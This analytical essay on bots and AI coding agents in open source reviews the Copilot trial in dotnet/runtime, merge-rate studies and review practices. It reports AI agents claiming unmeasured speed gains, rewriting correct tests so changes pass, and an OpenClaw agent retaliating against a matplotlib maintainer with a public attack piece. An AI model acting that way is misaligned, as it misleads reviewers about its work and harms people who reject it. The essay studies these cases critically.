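Shi and Gong's explanation is that a predictable bot with a stable name gives people something to organise their work around. People learn what the bot will do and settle into clearer roles. Two findings support this. The measures changed sharply in the month a project adopted its bot, even though projects did so in different years. The statistical link between bot activity and fewer cascades also disappeared once the researchers accounted for repeated collaboration and specialised roles.

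But the study had no comparison group of projects without bots, and conflict had been rising before adoption. If maintainers install a bot during an unusually bad month, conflict will probably fall afterwards whatever the bot does. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there. This makes a temporary spike a less likely explanation, but new maintainers or rules introduced at the same time as the bot could have had the same lasting effect.

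The rise in repeated collaboration is also ambiguous, because losing newcomers can raise the score. Suppose a project has five regular contributors and five newcomers each month who never return. The overlap with the previous three months is 5 out of 25 people, or 0.2, and half of the month's contributors are still active three months later, so the score is the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35. If newcomers stop coming, the score rises to 1. So if the stale bot drove newcomers away, as its critics claim, the project could appear to have become more cohesive.

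Some of the projects may also have been new or dormant before they adopted a bot. Shi and Gong could calculate a conflict rate for only 2,383 projects in the earlier year, apparently because the rest had no active human contributors. The projects without contributors would have had little or no repeated collaboration at first, so part of the average increase may reflect projects becoming active.

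Another measure tracks how people remember bots by counting phrases such as "keeps doing this". Shi and Gong give the example of a comment that Dependabot is opening yet another duplicate pull request. They treat the comment as a sign that the bot has become a recognised participant, which it may be, but it is also a complaint about noise.

Vaccargiu and colleagues also found that people's comments in the Ethereum projects expressed more gratitude and less confusion after a bot's message than before it. But people tend to ask questions early in a discussion and thank one another near the end, so the tone might have improved without the bot.

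Shi and Gong's results are weak evidence about the bots that people complained about most, because a project can benefit from automatic updates and still lose contributors to a stale bot. In 78% of their projects, the first bot did routine technical work, and in 1,200 projects it was Dependabot. Only 60 projects started with a communication bot, a category that includes bots that close inactive discussions.

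Shi and Gong limit their claims to bots that follow fixed rules. Their explanation depends on people learning what to expect from a bot, which is harder with a coding agent because it is less predictable.

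## GitHub Copilot's first ten months in the .NET runtime

On 19 May 2025, the day GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent, the maintainers of the .NET runtime began using it in the project's public repository, dotnet/runtime. They learned what to expect from the agent by giving it real work. The runtime executes programs built on .NET, Microsoft's free platform for building and running software, and includes hundreds of basic libraries. Its code is open source and about 14 million lines long. Financial systems and phone games both depend on it, so a bad change can affect millions of people.

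A maintainer starts the agent by assigning it an issue or typing a request. The agent copies the repository to an isolated computer in the cloud, changes the code, tries to build and test it, and opens a pull request. In dotnet/runtime, only people with maintainer rights can ask the agent for a pull request, so maintainers requested all of its work, unlike the unsolicited contributions some other projects receive.

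The fullest account of the trial is Stephen Toub's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026). Toub is a Microsoft engineer who helps maintain the project and was one of the agent's heaviest users. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the trial looking successful. But Toub describes many failures, and anyone can read the pull requests.

### A fix that hid the fault

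One early pull request, number 115733, concerned regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. According to LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025), one pattern made the search code crash. Instead of reporting no match, the code tried to read past the end of the text.

The agent added a check that stopped the code from reading too far. Toub asked it to consider why the code had gone past the end in the first place. The agent replied with an explanation but did not change its fix. The fix would have stopped the crash but left the fault that caused it, which might have affected other patterns.

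The agent's tests did not run at first because the agent had not added the new file to the project, and they failed once they ran. The agent could not access the packages it needed to build and test the code, and the team closed the pull request without merging it.

Forum commenters had made much the same complaint about Repairnator's patches. But unlike the maintainers who received those patches, Toub knew that a machine had written the change. The agent could answer questions, as Monperrus had hoped bots would, but its answer did not lead to a better fix.

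All of this happened in public, and another early pull request drew more than a hundred comments, many of them hostile. The conversation was eventually locked. Some critics claimed that Microsoft had forced the team to use the agent, but Toub denied it. Microsoft did not respond when LeadDev asked whether it set targets for the agent's use.

Toub blames many of the early failures on poor preparation. By default, the agent's computer blocked most internet access, so the agent could not download packages the runtime needs. It also had no instructions for building the project. It submitted code it could not compile, so reviewers had to find mistakes that a compiler would normally catch.

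### What the 67.9% merge rate leaves out

By 22 March 2026, the agent had opened 878 pull requests. Maintainers had merged 535, another 253 had closed without merging, and 90 were still open. Toub gives a success rate of 67.9%, which leaves out the open requests:

535 / (535 + 253) = 67.9%

Counting open requests as unmerged lowers the rate to 535 / 878, or 60.9%. The same change lowers everyone's rate, but it lowers the agent's more than that of Microsoft's staff:

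| Who opened the pull requests | Number | Merge rate, leaving out open requests | Merge rate, counting open requests as unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| Other people | 1,411 | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| Bots such as Dependabot | 810 | 85.9% | 82.2% |
| Copilot's agent | 878 | 67.9% | 60.9% |

Neither rate shows how the agent would compare with a person on the same work, because the team did not assign tasks at random. Staff kept more of the complex work for themselves and gave the agent smaller, clearer tasks, which should have raised its merge rate.

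Other differences lowered the agent's merge rate. A programmer can try an idea, find that it doesn't work and never open a pull request, while the agent opens one for every attempt. Fifty-six of its closed pull requests contained no changes, for example because the maintainer had changed their mind or someone had already fixed the problem. Leaving those out as well raises the merge rate to 73%.

A closed pull request can also be useful. Toub once asked the agent to try a new way of searching text. The agent wrote hundreds of lines of code, measurements showed that the idea wasn't worth adopting, and Toub closed the request. To see how common such cases were, Toub had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 253 closed requests by reason. It attributed 41 to a wrong approach and 46 to useful exploration, a rejected design or a problem that no longer needed fixing. Counting those 46 as successes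 gives what Toub calls a "value delivery" rate of 73.7%. But Toub did not reclassify people's closed requests, so this rate isn't comparable to the 87.1% for Microsoft staff.

A merged change may also be incomplete. In one case, a developer reported that code for decoding Base64, a way of writing data as text, failed on some inputs containing spaces. The agent fixed the reported case correctly but did not look beyond it, and the team merged the change. The developer then found other versions of the same problem and had to open another pull request to fix them.

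This case counts as a success and would not appear in Toub's only direct measure of quality, the share of merged changes that maintainers later undid. They undid three of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%), a difference Toub says is too small to mean anything. The measure also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### How much the setup instructions helped

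In May 2025, the team gave the agent access to the packages it needed and wrote an instruction file listing the commands that build each part of the project. The team added instructions as the agent repeated mistakes. For example, the agent tended to write tests that checked the exact wording of an error message, which would fail on a computer set to another language. The instructions now prohibit such tests. They also include the fact that the agent runs on Linux, so that the agent can warn reviewers when it couldn't test a change for Windows.

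Toub reports that, excluding requests still open, 38.1% of the agent's pull requests were merged before the first setup changes and 69% afterwards. He concludes that "preparation matters more than the model". This is plausible, since a human programmer who couldn't compile anything would struggle too. But the first figure is based on very few pull requests. The agent opened only 24 in May, so 38.1% must mean 8 merges out of 21. The second figure covers almost ten months, during which the models improved and the team learned which tasks to assign.

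June and July 2025 are a fairer comparison, because other things had less time to change. Maintainers merged 25 of the 36 pull requests from those months, which is also 69%. This supports Toub's view that the setup changes caused most of the early improvement.

The later trend is less clear. Excluding open pull requests, the monthly merge rate rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in the first three months of 2026, but not steadily, and it was only about 60% from August to October.

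The most recent rates are probably too high, because successes are recorded sooner than failures. Half of the merges happened within about two days, but the repository closes an inactive draft only after 30 days. No draft opened after 20 February could have expired by the time Toub collected the data, and 54 of the 140 pull requests from March were still open. Some of those would eventually merge, but many of the failures had not happened yet.

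Microsoft does not appear to have published later figures for dotnet/runtime, but in September 2026 Toub described using Copilot to rewrite a different project in the programming language Rust, in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The rewrite produced 800,000 lines of code, and Toub says it would have been unaffordable before agents. Agents can evidently take on much larger jobs than most of those in the trial.

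### How choosing tasks can raise the merge rate

The agent's merge rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Toub gives these figures, again leaving out open requests:

| Task | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unneeded code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Writing tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Fixing bugs | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
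| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Improving performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Another 26 pull requests fitted none of these categories and had a merge rate of 11.5%.

Clean-up suits the agent because a maintainer can say exactly what to remove. Toub once asked it to delete checks for old versions of .NET, and it changed 112 files. But it searched only part of the repository at first, and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

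Performance work is harder because someone has to find out whether a change makes the program faster. The agent could write complicated optimisations if a maintainer told it what to do, but it sometimes claimed large speed improvements that it had not measured. The team does not merge any performance change without measurements, whoever wrote it. The team later taught the agent to run speed tests through an existing bot and revise its code based on the results.

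Toub learned what to delegate partly through an informal experiment in October 2025, using a phone at a children's birthday party to assign the agent more than 20 issues that seemed clear and manageable. One was a subtle fault in an unfamiliar part of the regular expression code. Toub thought a person might have needed hours or a day to find it, but the agent produced a one-line fix that took five minutes to review. Another task, on a Windows security function, took more than 20 commits and ended with a closed pull request. Toub concluded that the agent was excellent at making well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems and relatively poor at design.

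A team that learns this can raise its merge rate even if the agent never improves. Suppose maintainers always merge 85% of the agent's clean-up work and 55% of its performance work. If they assign it 20 clean-up tasks and 80 performance tasks, they will merge 17 + 44 = 61 of the 100. If they later assign it 80 clean-up tasks and 20 performance tasks, they will merge 68 + 11 = 79.

Toub accepts that the success rates depend on which tasks the team chose to attempt. The account does not give the mix of tasks for each month, so readers cannot calculate how much of the rise came from better choices. Task selection can also distort the rates within a category. The team rarely gave the agent work on the runtime's C++ code, which was difficult for it, and Toub warns that the merge rates there look "deceptively high" because maintainers picked the tasks so carefully.

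Choosing tasks this way is good trust calibration. The maintainers learned where the agent was likely to fail, so they could avoid pull requests that would waste reviewers' time. But another team shouldn't expect to merge 70% of an agent's work if it assigns tasks indiscriminately. To measure the agent's own ability, the maintainers could have randomly assigned half of a set of suitable issues to the agent and half to people, then compared the results.

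Excluding pull requests that were still open, the ten people who used the agent most had a merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60. Toub takes this as evidence that success did not depend mainly on experience with the tool. That seems fair, but everyone who used the agent had maintainer rights, so even the occasional users probably knew the project well, and these rates are weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

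### Who reviewed and corrected the work

A small group did much of the assigning and reviewing. Ten people requested about 58% of the agent's pull requests, and two of them, Toub and the maintainer jkotas, requested about 28%. Those two also wrote 36% of the human comments on the agent's work. Toub does not report how often the person who requested a change also approved it, which would show how often someone independent had checked the work.

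The maintainers didn't accept everything the agent produced. They added their own commits to 52.3% of its merged pull requests, while only 10.3% of people's merged pull requests contained commits from anyone other than the author. The agent's merged pull requests had a median of ten comments, compared with seven for people's. Toub sees the comments as evidence of real review, although the count includes the agent's own replies and messages from bots.

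Among the agent's pull requests that were no longer open, maintainers merged 86.2% of those with human commits and 55.1% of those without. This doesn't prove that human corrections caused the higher merge rate, because people are more likely to correct a change that already looks promising. Many of the corrected requests were also still open, and counting all open requests as unmerged lowers the rates to 70.7% and 52.9%.

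An AI reviewer also comments on every pull request in the repository. Maintainers can request a more thorough one, which under dotnet/runtime's code-review instructions must be "polite but very skeptical", examine the code before reading the author's description, and then treat that description as a set of claims to check. This is a sensible precaution, but the team still wants experienced people to validate the changes.

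Accountability was clearer here than with Repairnator. Maintainers could see that an agent had written a change, and a colleague had asked for it. Toub says the .NET team takes full ownership of everything it ships. dotnet/runtime's instructions for agents also require a visible note when an agent posts from a person's account, though the person can tell the agent to omit it.

### When requests outpaced reviewers

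On 6 January 2026, during a flight across the United States, Toub used the agent to open nine pull requests with only a phone. Toub estimated that changes this complex would each take at least 30 to 60 minutes to review, so a few hours on a phone had created perhaps five to nine hours of review work, much of it for colleagues. A week later, three of the requests were still open, even though Toub had been reminding people about them. Maintainers eventually merged seven of the nine.

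Toub concluded that one person can now "generate PRs faster than a team can review them" and that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. The number of new agent pull requests per month rose from 24 in May 2025 to 196 in February 2026. The number of people reviewing them each month also rose, from 12 to 80, but the ten most active reviewers wrote 61% of the comments over the whole period.

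The closed pull requests are further, less direct evidence of a shortage of reviewers. Of the 253, 112 were abandoned, mostly drafts that expired because nobody reviewed them within 30 days. Toub calls these failures of backlog management. A maintainer had requested every one of them, so nobody may take responsibility for work even when everyone knows who asked for it.

However, a lack of reviewer time may not explain all 112. Asking the agent for a change takes little effort, and some maintainers had probably lost interest in what they had asked for. The 112 may also include many of the pull requests that contained no changes, which left nothing to review. Toub says drafts expired throughout the ten months, so the rapid growth in early 2026 cannot be the whole explanation.

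### Tests that preserve faults

Reviewers had to read a lot of test code, which made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added in merged pull requests, compared with 49.9% in a random sample of 500 merged pull requests by people. Toub found the agent's tests useful but often repetitive, and warns that some can treat a fault as correct behaviour.

For example, suppose a shop's program should give free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but it mistakenly charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. An agent that assumes the program is correct may write a test that expects the charge, and the test will pass. When a programmer later corrects the mistake, the test will fail. It will look as though the correction broke the program, and the programmer might even undo it.

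If an agent writes both the code and its tests, passing tests show that the two agree, but both may reflect the same misunderstanding. Neither continuous integration nor a coverage report would reveal this. Auto-merge is therefore riskier for such an agent than it was for Dependabot, because the tests usually existed before Dependabot's update and the bot didn't write them.

Toub doesn't say how many tests of this kind the agent wrote or how many reached the runtime. Other developers have also found that the agent's tests need checking. In *GitHub Copilot Agent for Unit Tests*, McCarter (2026) describes using it to add missing tests to a set of open source .NET libraries. The agent produced valuable tests, but it also deleted code and followed the project's conventions inconsistently.

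An agent can also change existing tests that are correct. One of the issues Toub assigned at the birthday party proposed that .NET should reject certain unusual regular expressions. The agent made the change neatly and altered the tests that then failed. When Toub read the altered tests, he saw that the originals recorded a deliberate decision to accept the expressions, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. A maintainer who checked only whether the tests passed could have merged the pull request.

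Toub recommends telling the agent not to assume that the code it tests is correct. It would also help to give the agent the expected results, taken from a specification or from someone who knows what the program should do. In the delivery example, a maintainer would only have to state that an order of exactly £50 qualifies for free delivery. A test based on that rule would fail until someone fixed the program.

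## How agents' pull requests are reviewed across public repositories

The .NET maintainers chose the tasks they gave Copilot, and experienced engineers corrected much of its work. To learn whether other projects take the same care, researchers have to find agents' pull requests among the millions on GitHub and then work out from the public record who read them.

### How researchers find agents' pull requests

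Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, but work by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appears under a developer's account, so researchers identify it by other traces. For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh searched for branches whose names began with "codex/" or "cursor/" and for pull requests that listed Claude as a co-author.

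A developer can switch off some of these traces, as *Agentic Much?* points out, or submit an agent's code as their own. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes software trained to recognise each agent's habits, even when the pull request comes from a person's account. But most studies treat any pull request without a known trace as human-written.

Counting agents' pull requests as human can make agents and people look more alike than they are, as with Repairnator's disguised patches. Suppose maintainers merge 85% of people's requests and 60% of agents', and a fifth of the requests counted as human are agents' work. The human merge rate will appear to be 80%, and the gap between people and agents will appear to be 20 percentage points instead of 25. This assumes that maintainers merge hidden agent work at the same rate as labelled agent work, which may be wrong if developers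 tidy up the hidden work before submitting it.

Much of the research uses the AIDev dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). The first version, in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535 pull requests. The version that runs to 1 August 2025 has 932,791, which five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 repositories. Codex opened about 87% of these pull requests, although OpenAI had released it only in May.

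Most researchers use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that had more than 100 stars. Restricting the data to popular projects changes the results considerably. *Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?*, a student report by Ahmed, Waheed and Souati, counted a request as a failure if someone closed it unmerged or it was inactive for more than 180 days. By that measure, 8.18% of requests failed in the full dataset and 22.79% in the popular projects. The full dataset includes many small repositories whose owners may merge an agent's work with little scrutiny.

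AIDev also misses projects where agents work without opening pull requests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* identified 7,102 repositories with Claude Code commits from AIDev's period, 79% of which were missing from AIDev's records of Claude Code. Searching commits, however, found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories, because projects often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which erases the agent's name.

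### Merge rates in popular Python projects

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues published one of the broader comparisons in July 2026. From 489 Python repositories in the AIDev dataset, all with at least 100 stars, they collected the pull requests that people or bots had closed or merged by 20 November 2025. Agents had opened 9,428 of the 220,612 requests. The merge rate was 77% for agents and about 85% for people. This gap is much smaller than the one between older bots and people across GitHub.

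The merge rates for individual agents varied widely:

| Agent | Closed or merged requests | Merge rate, leaving out open requests | Estimated rate after adjusting for the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for each repository's typical merge rate. Claude Code ranks above Codex in this column, which suggests that Codex did much of its work in projects that merge nearly everything. However, the adjusted difference between the two was not statistically significant, and Claude Code had opened few pull requests.

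People who use agents may also differ from those who don't. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that accounted for this by comparing Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same developers and projects. Maintainers still merged the agent's requests less often. This is a fairer comparison, though the developers may have given the agent different work from their own.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also used software to group agents' requests by topic. Documentation was the largest group, followed by dependencies and tests, and they concluded that developers mainly use agents for repetitive, simple work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a different mix in AIDev's popular projects, where 43% of agents' requests added features, 24% fixed faults and 12% changed documentation.

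The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the topic study, the researchers split new features among several categories, such as user interfaces, cloud services and connections to language models, but kept documentation largely together. A category can therefore rank first because it was divided less finely. The study also covered only Python. Its merge rates, which again exclude open requests, are more informative than its ranking of categories. They were generally high for automated build scripts and dependency changes, and lower for connections to language models and new functions.

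### Why agents' requests fail

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not investigate why requests failed, but they cite *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, which examined 353 unmerged requests. The agent had clearly failed in 36% of them, for example by breaking tests. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for closing.

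Clear failures accounted for 48% of Codex's unmerged pull requests but only 24% of Devin's. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) attributes 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity, and describes a request that Devin closed after seven days without activity. Devin's low merge rate therefore partly reflects how long people left its requests waiting. An agent that kept the same requests open would have a higher merge rate in studies that exclude open requests.

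Estimates of how often failed automatic checks were the problem also vary. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study of 306 unmerged fixes that attributed 6.9% to failed checks and 17.3% to inactivity. Ahmed and colleagues attributed about 27% of 7,646 failures to failed checks, but two language models chose the reasons and agreed only 44.7% of the time. Studies in which people read the requests deserve more weight.

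### How much depends on the repository

An agent's average across projects is a poor guide to what will happen in any one of them if some merge agents' work at once and others leave it for weeks. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much projects differ. The main comparison covered 280 repositories, with 10,623 pull requests from agents and 36,102 from people, all closed or merged by 30 July 2025.

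Russo divided the variation in waiting times into differences between repositories and differences among requests to the same repository. The repository's share is:

share = variance between repositories / (variance between + variance within)

This share was 30% for agents, or 1.09 / (1.09 + 2.53), and 17% for people, or 0.62 / (0.62 + 3.00). Russo used a logarithmic scale so that a few very long waits would not dominate, and adjusted for factors such as request size and project popularity.

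The variance in waiting time between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. If a request typically waited ten hours in an average repository, then in a repository one standard deviation slower, an agent's request would wait about 28 hours and a person's about 22. Refusals also varied more between repositories for agents than for people, but the number of comments did not clearly do so.

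Russo could not establish the cause. Projects may have unwritten rules about agents, or the people who use agents may differ between projects. Agents' requests also varied more in size between repositories than people's did. Authors determine the size before review, so some of the difference probably arises before maintainers get involved.

Written rules were too rare to explain much. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent opened a pull request, while 169 had an instruction file for agents, such as AGENTS.md. Many projects had apparently set up an agent without telling contributors whether agents' work was welcome. These data cover only the first seven months of 2025, and more projects may have written policies since.

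### Why pooled comparisons of agents mislead

Of 392 repositories in another part of Russo's analysis, 285 received work from only one of the five agents. This makes it hard to tell whether a high merge rate reflects a good agent or a lenient project. If one agent works only in a project that merges 90% of requests and another only in a project that merges 50%, the first will look far better even if both write equally good code, no matter how many requests are collected from those two projects.

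A statistical adjustment like the one Mazloomzadeh and colleagues made is an improvement, but unless the data include projects where several agents work, it depends on the assumption that lenient projects are no more likely to choose one agent than another. Comparing agents within the other 107 repositories would be more convincing, especially if maintainers assigned similar tasks to each agent.

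Large datasets can also give a false impression of precision, because requests to the same repository tend to have similar outcomes. A standard formula estimates how many independent requests a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × repository's share)

Differences between the 392 repositories accounted for 39% of the variation in agents' waiting times. One hundred requests from one repository therefore provide about as much information about the average wait across projects as two or three requests from different repositories. A study of thousands of requests from a few busy projects may have much less evidence than it seems to.

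### Whether fast merges show careless trust

In the repositories Russo compared, 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment. This doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted agents too much, although two minutes is rarely enough to read a substantial change.

But the person who merged the change may own the project and have no obligation to ask anyone else. Owners and members of a project started 43.8% of agents' requests and wrote 27.8% of people's. If they made all the fast merges, those merges would account for about 22% of the agents' requests they started (9.6 / 43.8) and about 10% of the requests they wrote themselves (2.9 / 27.8). Accounting for ownership would then reduce the gap from threefold to twofold. This estimate is rough because Russo could not identify who had started a fifth of the agents' requests.

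The developer may also have read the code before the request opened. Someone using Codex can inspect the finished change and open a pull request only if they like it. Copilot opens the request itself, so people correct its work in public. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found visible feedback or human corrections in 29 of 49 merged Copilot requests, but in only one of 167 merged Codex requests. This difference in workflow may explain the gap, but so would people trusting Codex more or giving it easier tasks.

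People also seem to have been selective about which agent changes they review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that among projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of tests may be riskier than it looks, because the .NET team found that agents sometimes write tests that treat a fault as correct behaviour.

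Fast merges are therefore good evidence that nobody else examined the change beforehand, but weak evidence of carelessness. A better test of carelessness would be whether people later had to undo or repair fast-merged changes more often than reviewed changes of the same type and size. If not, the people who merged them quickly probably knew which changes were safe.

### Who counts as an independent reviewer

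Agarwal and colleagues examined the history of 2,860 repositories that had received requests from both agents and people. On average, the merged requests in a project had the following reviewers:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
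| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' requests received independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%, about half the figure for people.

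For accountability, it makes more sense to treat the agent as a tool, because the person who asked for the change has to answer for it. That person may still be a good reviewer, since they know what they asked for and did not write the code.

Human review of agents' pull requests has become more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. These figures pool all requests, while the table gives each project equal weight and covers a longer period. The median time to merge an agent's request also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. Most of the improvement came from more requests getting some review, often from the person who had started the agent, rather than from more people taking part in reviews.

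Less encouragingly, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that human reviewers are approving agents' code more often and scrutinizing it less. More projects may be starting to review agents' work while each reviewer gradually relaxes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open source projects for AI research and development up to mid-2026. Even in a fixed group of active repositories, the share of merged requests with a formal review by someone other than the author fell to a median of 40%. Human comments per thousand lines of code have roughly halved since early 2024. This may not mean that people commented less, since the rate would also halve if agents doubled the amount of code and the number of comments stayed the same. The fall in independent reviews is more worrying, and it fits Amplifying's finding that 56% of agents' merged requests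 had no human reviewer other than the author.

### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage of human attention. In repositories that adopt coding agents, automated review has already overtaken human review, according to research cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). Comment counts are therefore a poor measure of human oversight, because a pull request can have a long discussion in which no person takes part.

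*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compares agents' pull requests in AIDev that only people had commented on with those that only AI reviewers had commented on. The merge rate was 68.37% with human reviewers and 45.20% with AI reviewers. Chowdhury and Ferdous do not specify whether these rates include open requests.

This doesn't show that AI reviewers made requests less likely to succeed. An AI reviewer often comments on every request automatically, while people choose the ones they think are worth reviewing. Requests that no person chose would probably have done badly anyway. To measure the AI reviewer's effect, a project could switch it on for a random half of its requests.

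Chowdhury and Ferdous provide more direct evidence by estimating how much of each AI reviewer's feedback was useful. The average was below 60% for 12 of 13 tools. Maintainers who have to sort through such comments may save little time, much like people who used the noisy bots of earlier years.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) used tests to judge whether reviews identified real problems. All the AI tools scored well below human reviewers, though the tools often wrote more comments. They rarely commented on design, documentation or maintainability, which often depend on conventions a newcomer to the project wouldn't know. The paper suggests writing these conventions down where the tools can read them, as the .NET team did. The results date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

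*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### What happens after the merge

Merge rate doesn't measure whether the code worked, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also looked for later faults in 2,275 merged requests from agents and the same number from people. They used the SZZ method, which finds commits that appear to fix a bug and traces the corrected lines back to the change that introduced them. Agents' requests introduced bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less often.

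The method makes many mistakes, however. An earlier test of the software the study used found that only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and that it flagged 67% of the changes that had. The reassuring result could therefore hide a large difference between agents and people, in either direction. Suppose 12 of an agent's changes and 24 of a person's caused bugs. The software correctly flags two-thirds of them, or 8 and 16, and wrongly flags another 18 in each group. The totals are 26 and 34, so a person who caused twice as many bugs appears to have caused only about 30% more.

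*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* measured how often commits were undone. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for people in the same projects. It was also lower for Aider than for people (0.17% against 0.90%), and higher for OpenHands (1.38% against 1.03%). The .NET trial likewise found little sign that maintainers undid agents' changes more often. But people usually undo a change because it causes obvious trouble, so these rates miss faults that nobody notices or that someone fixes with a later change.

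The same study identified the commit that came just before each human bug fix in the same file, then compared agents' share of these commits with their share of all commits. The ratio for Claude Code was 0.33, the same as if agents wrote 30% of a project's commits but only 10% of those just before a fix. A ratio below 1 suggests that agents' commits cause fewer bugs than their number would predict. However, the measure counts only bugs that people fixed. It misses an agent's mistakes when developers ask the agent to repair them, and over half of Claude Code's commits were apparently bug fixes.

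Other findings also suggest that agents' code is harder to maintain. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study of about 110,000 pull requests in which agents' code was less likely than people's to survive and more likely to need further changes. They also cite research that found that agents' work contained more redundant code and that reviewers rarely objected to it. Frequent rewriting is not always bad, since a team may use an agent for a quick first version that it plans to replace. Redundant code is harder to justify, because a maintainer who later fixes a fault in one copy has to know about the others to fix them too.

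## The agent that publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Studies of merge rates don't track what happens after a pull request is merged or closed. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, after he closed its pull request. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts unattended. Unlike the .NET team, matplotlib's maintainers had not asked for an agent's help.

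### From a closed request to a public attack

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could combine lists of numbers faster if it replaced a function called column_stack. He measured the benefit, described the solution and posted it as a "good first issue", a label for tasks that suit newcomers. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took him longer than making the change himself would have.

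The agent opened its pull request on 10 February. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes a first attempt that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files without checking what data each use handled. The project's tests failed almost immediately, and the agent submitted a narrower version that passed.

In the same post, the agent explains its work and confidently gives three rules for making the replacement safely, one of which is wrong. For two tables of numbers, the agent recommends placing one below the other and then swapping rows and columns. If each table has three rows and two columns, column_stack produces three rows and four columns, but the agent's method produces two rows and six columns. The final code presumably avoided this case, since it passed the tests.

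Shambaugh closed the request. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline compiled that week, quotes his reasons: the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and the issue was for human contributors. The agent publicly attacked him within about 40 minutes.

The agent also published a log of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). According to the log, the agent searched Shambaugh's GitHub record, found at least seven merged performance improvements and accused him of hypocrisy, because matplotlib had merged his 25% speed-up but he had closed the agent's 36% one. The log leaves out the fact that Shambaugh had found the 36% improvement too. Its list of lessons includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The attack was about 1,100 words long and contained factual errors. In it, the agent blamed the closure on insecurity, and it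 linked to the attack from the pull request.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that such an attack would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was new. He also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. The agent apologised later on 11 February, calling its response "inappropriate and personal". The attack stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept sending changes to other projects.

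The attack persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. His count is rough and he was the target of the attack, but it suggests that an apology on the pull request did little for readers who never saw it.

### How far a person directed the attack

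The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes telling the agent to find bugs, open pull requests, check for replies and blog about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

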